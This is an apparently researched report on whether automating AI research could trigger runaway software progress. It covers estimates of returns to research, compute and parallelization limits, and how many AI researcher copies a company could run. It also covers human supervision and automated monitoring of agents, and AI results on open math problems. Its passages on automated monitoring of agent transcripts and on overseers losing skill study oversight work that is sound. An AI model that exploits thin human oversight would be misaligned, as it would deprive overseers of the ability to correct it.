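Evidence from elite economics departments fits a rising burden better. These departments have become more selective since 1989 and spend more on each student, yet their graduates publish about as much in leading journals as earlier ones did. That could mean a newcomer now needs more preparation to make the same contribution. But leading economics journals also accept a smaller share of submissions than they used to, which would hold down publication counts even if new economists were better prepared. The extra spending went largely to more generous funding for students, and it is unknown whether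 advisers also spent more time with them.

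## Diminishing returns in AI research

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better software reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They found no clear slowdown in this progress after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

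Progress can stay steady even as ideas get harder to find, because many more people are now looking for them. Estimates suggest that each improvement in AI software takes more research than the last, but the difficulty rises much more slowly than in most fields economists have studied. It may rise slowly enough for fully automated research to keep speeding itself up. The evidence for this is thin, though, and comes from a period when developers were also using far more compute every year.

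### How progress can speed up while ideas get harder

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI system that does all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. It starts as a single copy that writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two copies.

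In one version of the example, each doubling takes 50 per cent more papers than the one before. The two copies write the next three papers in a month and a half, and then four copies write 4.5 papers in just over a month. In another version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up in the first because the workforce doubles while the work grows by only 50%. If the work also doubled, progress would continue at the same pace. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, where r is the returns to research effort, so the work doubles each time when r is 1.

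Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an r above 1. The β of 0.2 for chips corresponds to an r of about 5, compared with an r of about 0.3 for the US economy. Chip companies still had to hire many more engineers, because making chips denser did not produce more engineers. Once AI systems could do all of a researcher's work, better AI software would provide the extra researchers.

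### Estimates of r for software

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought gives a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution. Most programmers also do not design new algorithms, so their numbers are an imprecise measure of research effort.

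In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published more careful estimates in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* According to the paper, the best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes and record how much each one improves its play. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests and converted better play into an equivalent gain in computing time. It estimated r at 0.83, slightly below 1, but the standard error of 0.15 means that a value above 1 can't be ruled out.

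For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate over several years, and it used the number of publishing authors as a proxy for research effort. The table gives its central estimates. The last column is 2^(1/r). If the research were automated, it would speed up wherever this figure is below 2.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before |
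|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but each of those four is based on a single growth rate, and none is clearly above 1 statistically. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess and did not think the evidence was strong enough to predict runaway progress from software alone.

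Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three branches of AI in 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include 1. The reinforcement learning interval is too wide to be of much use, because at an r of 0.38 each doubling takes about six times as much research as the one before, while at 2.71 it takes only 1.3 times as much.

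Forethought had tried to allow for progress that such estimates leave out, including improvements made after a model's main training run and entirely new abilities, and its best guess for r was between 1 and 4. Eth and Davidson then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because they were asking what would happen on fixed hardware. One reason for the cut is a version of the low-hanging fruit explanation. Whenever developers acquired more compute, they could try algorithms that nobody had tried at that scale and find the easy ones first. If the hardware stopped growing, they would no longer reach new scales where easy improvements were still available.

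### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates imply if AI systems take over all AI research. They averaged the estimates for the three branches, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. A β of 1.01 means that ideas get harder to find, so percentage growth would fade if the number of human researchers stayed fixed.

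Under full automation, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, where A is software efficiency. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They start from a recent estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The nine doublings then take

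4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, AI systems would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

The calculation does not account for any shortage of compute or data. It also keeps r at its past level while software becomes about 500 times as efficient, although Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

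Another assumption is that a gain in training efficiency is equivalent to an equal gain in the number of researchers. More efficient training lets a company build a better system, whereas running more copies of the same system requires making it more efficient to run. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a better system is equivalent to. The number could be higher than the calculation assumes, since many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. The forecast also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding a large automated workforce.

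The λ value of 1.40 is harder to accept, since it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because they expect some work to be duplicated. The data are too sparse to separate λ from β well, so the ratio r is more reliable than either. But r determines only whether progress speeds up. How fast it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, so the table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ while keeping r at 1.39.

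| λ | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until growth is ten times as fast | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 500-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 4,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 87% | 30 months | 65,000-fold |

A lower λ delays the tenfold speed-up by about a year at most. But it also means software has to improve much more before growth reaches that speed, so r has to stay above 1 through many more discoveries.

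Progress can still be fast at first if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and automated research starts by doubling software efficiency in a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in just under a year before progress slows substantially.

### Whether researchers or compute made the progress

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who publish in a field. The count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrows, and it includes many authors who contribute nothing to leading AI systems. These errors distort r only if the number of missing or irrelevant people grows at a different rate from the rest. If papers on language models multiplied while the fields behind them grew slowly, total effort grew less than the count suggests, and the true r is higher. The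 true r would also be higher if new researchers were less able than earlier ones. If the neighbouring fields grew faster than the field being counted, the true r is lower.

The growth of compute is a more serious problem, because it coincided with the growth in researchers and could explain much of the progress credited to them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the older network design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

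Much of the missing gain appeared when the models got larger. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues trained models to a higher standard. They extrapolated to the amount of compute that developers used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of that gain, measured in doublings. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the extrapolation is very long, and the total is sensitive to small errors in the trend.

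If the result is roughly right, software can appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. If developers kept the design of a present-day transformer and only trained larger versions each year, its advantage over the LSTM would keep growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against the LSTM, one such design would seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against a standard transformer, the same design would always be twice as efficient, so its rate of improvement would be zero.

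An estimate of r is too high if it attributes all of this apparent growth to researchers. If the measured value is 1.39, the true value is below 1 when rising compute explains more than 28 per cent of the growth in software efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues do not measure that share directly, but their results make it easy to believe it is at least that large.

Their results also suggest that progress in AI depends on a few large discoveries. The switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gain they reconstructed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only about a fifth of all gains to the transformer, but cautioned that this could be too low if the design helped developers use more compute. If the higher share is correct, a smooth curve of past efficiency is a poor guide to how hard the next discovery of that size will be.

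### A narrower search for ideas

The next large discovery may depend on how widely people search for it. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' keywords were distributed. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Researchers changed their main area 918,862 times, and 54 per cent of those changes were moves into AI. Mid-career researchers with fairly good publication records were the most likely to move into AI.

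To track the supply of ideas, Lu and colleagues counted a noun in a paper's abstract as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. The share of new nouns jumped after the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, then declined each time. The number of nouns in use grew towards a ceiling and later dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The same cycle occurred in structural biology after two breakthroughs in determining protein shapes.

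Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough draws so many researchers to one approach that the field loses the variety that would have produced the next breakthrough. In Weitzman's model, new ideas come from combining existing ones, and the stock of ideas to combine can only grow. If Lu and colleagues are right, that stock can also shrink, because researchers stop working with some ideas. The remedy would then be to protect researchers who work on unfashionable approaches, whereas there is no way to replenish easy discoveries that have already been made.

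However, counting nouns is a poor way to measure new ideas. New names for old methods inflate the count, as they do in Milojević's count of concepts in titles, and a new method described in familiar words adds nothing to it. The number of nouns could also fall because researchers had agreed on common terms. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. They also found that AI gained more new nouns and lost fewer than the rest of computer science, and that its lead widened with each breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with a field running out of new ideas.

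The evidence that AI researchers have narrowed their attention is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are running out of ideas. So far, this narrowing has not visibly slowed progress in AI software. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the more recent estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, although the two figures come from different methods.

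### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and experiments use compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and used them to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change.

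The elasticity determines what it takes for automated research to keep speeding up while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for progress to keep speeding up |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 3, if compute has a weight of two thirds in research |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

The two-thirds weight is Ho and Whitfill's rough guess, based on how OpenAI divides its spending. None of their central estimates of r is close to 3. A β below 0 is less likely still, because progress could then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

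Two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model give opposite answers about whether researchers can easily replace compute. The first assumes that research depends on the total compute available for experiments. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. Under this assumption, that implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace compute.

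The second version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company runs at nearly the scale of its biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot replace large experiments at all.

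The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first version is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

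The dispute depends on how much developers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it reduces the compute needed to train the largest models by the same factor. If companies use the saved compute to build more capable models, the number of experiments they can run at close to full size stays the same. Extrapolating from small experiments would help only if automated researchers kept getting better at it.

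Gundlach and colleagues' results support the view that large experiments matter. An invention that helps mainly at large scale will look unimpressive in a small test, and researchers who can run only small tests may discard it. They found a modest gap between the transformer and the LSTM in the smallest models, but an enormous one when they extrapolated to large models.

Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviewed the possible limits in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They considered shortages of data, compute for training and running models, and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have released some useful figures, but outsiders still lack systematic data on how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments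 and running AI systems. Systematic data would help narrow the range for r.

### Limits on working in parallel and on speed

Even with unlimited compute, a company can use only so many researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes because they have to find, install and test improvements, often one after another. The idea production function has no such limit, since a large enough research effort, E, makes progress arbitrarily fast. The missing limit hardly matters when research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but it may matter a great deal when effort doubles within weeks.

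Trammell therefore adds another factor to the model, the ability to divide research among many workers and combine their results, which improves with technology. An r below 1 still rules out runaway progress, but with an r above 1 the outcome now depends on how fast this ability improves. If it improves at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, progress still runs away. If it lags behind the workforce but improves faster than technology in general, progress runs away later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

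Nobody has measured how quickly this ability improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Copies of a single AI system may reach that point early because they share biases. A million copies could concentrate on one approach even more than the human researchers in Lu and colleagues' data. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

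Some steps also take time however many researchers there are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the *generation time*, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one. The equations that Chan and colleagues use assume that improvements feed back instantly, and they predict infinite growth by a definite date when r is above 1. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

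The 17-month forecast has the same problem, even though it does not require infinite growth. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while companies can spend three months or more training a leading model. If improvements came only from a new model every three months, growth at ten times today's pace would require each model to be about 100 times as efficient as the last.

Developers could spend less time waiting for training runs by improving a model after its main run, or by shortening that run. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could use to train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time.

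Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens them, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and finally level off as AI systems approach the limits of their hardware, training data or basic design.

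## Whether the training burden carries over to AI research

Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, combine every reason why AI research gets harder, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from what researchers have to learn. Each person who does AI research still has to learn enough to reach the research frontier, but a company that uses AI systems as researchers can train one system and copy it. Copying may remove the burden of knowledge or replace it with other burdens that have much the same effect.

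### People who move into AI

AI has grown partly because researchers trained in other fields have moved into it. Lu and colleagues found that, among computer scientists, those in mid-career were the most likely to make this move. A database specialist who takes up language models already knows the mathematics and programming, and only has to learn what is specific to language models. Researchers may also be able to skip some of the older material. Someone who works on transformers has little use for detailed knowledge of the LSTM networks they replaced, much as Heisenberg had little use for classical electromagnetism.

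The supervision arithmetic implies that senior researchers in a field growing by 20 per cent a year spend 27 per cent of their time training newcomers if the training takes six years, but less than 3 per cent if it takes one year.

Publication records don't show how long these newcomers needed help or who gave it, so they can't be used to determine whether mentors have been scarce. Angrist and Diederichs found that elite economics departments had spare capacity for advising, but those departments did not expand as AI research has.

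### One education for every copy

A university that wants a hundred experts has to educate a hundred people, and then another hundred when they retire. A language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, which a company can copy like any other file. The developer therefore pays for training once, and every copy has the same knowledge.

Each copy has also read far more than any person could. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined a company that replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their suggestions included that the copies could review the entire research literature and that they might coordinate better than people do, because many would share the same parameters. Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) adds that language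 models learn from every discipline at once, which suits them to work that crosses fields.

In Benjamin Jones's model, part of β comes from researchers knowing a smaller and smaller share of their field as technology advances. That part disappears if every copy of an AI researcher can keep up with the whole field. An AI workforce could still use up the easy discoveries, because copying researchers does not replenish them. Economists have not measured how much of β comes from the burden of knowledge, so they can't say how much copying would help.

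Copies of an AI system would also avoid the decline in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimated for a growing human profession, because each copy is as able as the first.

### Two million to 200 million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers a single company could run on the computers it already has. They started from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives

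10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

A working day might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so they put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that the systems are as good as human experts and cost about as much to run as today's models, but neither is certain. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, though it takes them hours or days. An expert-level system might need to write much more text to reach its answers, which would make it cost more to run. The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, including what it would otherwise use to serve customers.

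The number of copies could still grow very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least four-fold a year, so the same budget would run at least 16 times as many copies after two years. A human profession could not grow that fast even if its senior members did nothing but teach. The world's total research effort currently grows by less than 5 per cent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

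More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, though. Forethought's interviewees imagined a company with 900 times as much labour, but guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. If progress rises as a power of labour, as in the idea production function, those guesses imply a λ between about 0.1 and 0.44, far below the 1.40 behind the 17-month forecast. The interviewees mostly blamed the time and computing power that experiments take, so their answers reflect a shortage of compute as well as duplicated work. There were only five interviewees, drawn from the interviewers' professional networks and questioned in March 2024.

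### Retraining each generation

Each new generation of AI models needs its own training run, but all copies of a model share that run. A three-month run spread over two million copies comes to about four seconds per copy, so the training time per AI researcher is negligible.

The delay matters because every copy of the new model has to wait for the same training run to finish. Suppose a company trains a model for three months and uses it for six months before replacing it. Training then takes half as long as the model's working life. For a person who trains for six years and works for thirty, it takes a fifth as long. Jeannot similarly argues that investment in a researcher can last longer than investment in AI. A researcher trained in their twenties may still be making discoveries and teaching others thirty years later, while computer hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years and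 developers must retrain models as knowledge advances.

Training an AI model differs from educating a researcher because the previous model can keep doing research, and reading new papers, while its successor is being trained. A long training run therefore delays an improvement without stopping research.

Retraining would slow progress more and more, as longer education might, only if each run took longer than the last. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast by Emberson and Edelman that the largest runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027. Developers can also shorten a run deliberately, as in Forethought's example, but only if efficiency keeps improving, and doing so gives up some of the gain in ability.

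Models also need training data, much of which has come from people. Chan and colleagues warn that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, and that people may struggle to provide useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed. AI research offers many chances to learn this way, more than biology, where feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

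### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A model can learn only from what people have recorded, and researchers leave a lot out of their papers. Jeannot argues that a doctoral supervisor passes on intuitions, habits of mind, a sense of which questions are worth asking and a feel for when to trust a result. He thinks no one can fully document these, because students acquire them by working alongside someone who already has them.

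AI research may be unusually easy to record, because almost all of it happens on computers. AI companies also have extensive data on how their own staff work. If a company manages to train a model on its researchers' judgement, every copy of the model has it, whereas a supervisor has to start again with each student.

Some evidence suggests that AI models' judgement is improving but still lags behind their other skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test based on past sessions between the company's researchers and its AI system, Claude. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's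 suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

In those moments, the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models would therefore be useful as a second opinion, but a company that let them make every decision might lose more from overruling good choices than it gained from correcting mistakes.

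Judgement matters less when someone has already defined success. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's own performance towards that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

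### The hours people spend on agents

Time spent instructing and checking agents is the closest parallel to supervising students. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

With enough agents, people cannot give each one even a little supervision. If 5,000 people supervised two million agents, the low end of the estimate for one company, each person would have 400. That leaves 72 seconds per agent in an eight-hour day. A doctoral student who receives 60 hours of supervision a year gets about 18 minutes per working day. A workforce of millions would be useful only if the agents worked with almost no human help, or if other AI systems supervised them.

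Anthropic already leaves most routine monitoring to AI. Its automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass only about 50 to people, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. But these systems check for dangerous behaviour, and a harmless agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

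Checking the work has been harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. The company now has Claude read every proposed change as well. In a test on past incidents at its claude.ai service, this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them.

A student who learns from a correction needs less help the next year and may eventually teach others, whereas an agent may need the same correction in its next task unless the developer records the lesson or trains it into a later model. If the developer does, every copy benefits. Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, although a copy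 of Claude again judged the results.

### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* went beyond counting code and estimated how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, doing most of each task from high-level instructions while people supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

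The table sets these figures beside OpenAI's.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in early 2025 | How much the code mattered, and how long people spent planning and reviewing it |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude did with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Whether these were the tasks that hold up progress |
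| Working time of OpenAI's agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Whether the work was any good; a slow agent adds more time than a fast one |
| Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI | Record high in August 2026 | The effect of having much more computing power |

These are measures of activity, and activity has grown faster than progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, who works at the evaluator METR, has examined why more code need not mean proportionally more research. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and half deciding what to build, and every project needs both, then cutting the coding time to zero would only double the number of projects the engineer could finish. An eight-fold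 rise in code therefore suggests that much of it is for less important work. Anthropic says its staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and make overdue repairs, work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Staff estimates are lower than the code figures but still high. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model as they would have without AI. In a wider survey by METR (2026), technical staff reported a median 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR found tentative reasons to doubt that even these gains were as large as reported.

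The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

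A doubling is a large effect, but much smaller than eight-fold growth in code would suggest. The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, almost everything outsiders know about automated AI research comes from patchy information that companies choose to release.

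None of these figures isolates the burden of knowledge. Agents could speed up progress because they know more than any one specialist, or because they work faster and around the clock. OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents do suggests that fast execution still matters more than breadth of knowledge. Use of the agents has grown for every type of research work, but high-level planning remains a minimal part of what they write.

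### If AI does the beginners' work

AI has already reduced the amount of help senior staff have to give. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with faulty experiments. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Fewer people also ask for technical help in one of the company's main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask instead.

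The same change can give newcomers fewer chances to learn from colleagues. A newcomer who asks a colleague to fix a script may also learn how the colleague thinks, and the colleague learns what the newcomer is working on. One Anthropic employee described each request sent to Claude rather than a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Jeannot expects the greater damage to come from institutions' incentives. If an AI system can do in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, a university may decide to admit fewer students and buy more computing power. Research output would rise at first, but later there would be fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few people with the expertise to understand and correct the AI systems. Chan and colleagues have a similar concern about AI research, where people who are less involved in the work may lose the skill to notice when something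 has gone wrong.

Part of this argument is sound. Supervising a student is worth a professor's time only if the student's hours of research are valuable enough, and they become less valuable when cheap agents can run the same experiments. But students can use agents too. A student who directs several of them may produce more than earlier students did, and would then be worth more of a professor's time.

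*The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, describes two ways AI could affect training. If institutions use AI mainly to replace junior researchers, newcomers will have fewer chances to practise under supervision. If AI takes over only the routine work, experienced scientists may have more time to mentor, and beginners can move on to harder problems sooner. The outcome depends partly on how employers use the time saved, because a department that responds by expecting more papers will leave no extra time for teaching.

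The evidence so far is thin. A letter by Zaccagnino and colleagues cites a study by Gross and others, which found that American graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were less likely to go into academic research if their dissertations contained text that appeared to be AI-generated. AI may have discouraged them, but students who already planned to leave may have put less effort into writing. The letter also cites studies in which some people learned and remembered less when AI did the thinking for them, although carefully designed tutoring systems reduced the harm. However, economists still credit research assistants about as often as they did in 2022, so they at least have not stopped using beginners.

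A shortage of experts would take years to appear after a field cut its intake of students. Suppose a field that isn't growing halves its intake, training takes six years, and one in thirty senior researchers retires each year. For the first six years the number of senior researchers does not change, because earlier students are still finishing. After sixteen years it has fallen by only about 14 per cent. If the field then admitted more students, the first of them would take another six years to finish training.

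## AI systems at work on open problems in mathematics and the laboratory sciences

A problem can stay open because it is very hard, because few people have worked on it, or because solving it takes more knowledge than any one person has. These reasons are hard to tell apart from the historical record, since people with similar training and limits made nearly every attempt. AI systems have different limits, so they provide a new test. They should struggle with what remains if a field has run out of easy discoveries, but should solve many open problems quickly if people only lacked the time to read the literature and work on every question.

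Solving an open problem does not show why an AI system succeeded, because it may have read more than any mathematician, tried more approaches, or been the first to look at the problem. Mathematics is the best field for testing such systems, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

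Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems it tried. For 42 per cent of the 372, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

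Several earlier attempts appear to have had lower success rates. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two by Google DeepMind, both on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results but did not give a failure rate. In the blog post *OpenAI, updated*, the pseudonymous number theorist Persiflage (2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them.

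| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Problems with new results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The lists of problems differ, so the rising share is only a rough guide to how much the models improved. Leech and colleagues also mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45 per cent, which suggests that success rates depend heavily on the choice of problems and the computing power used for each attempt.

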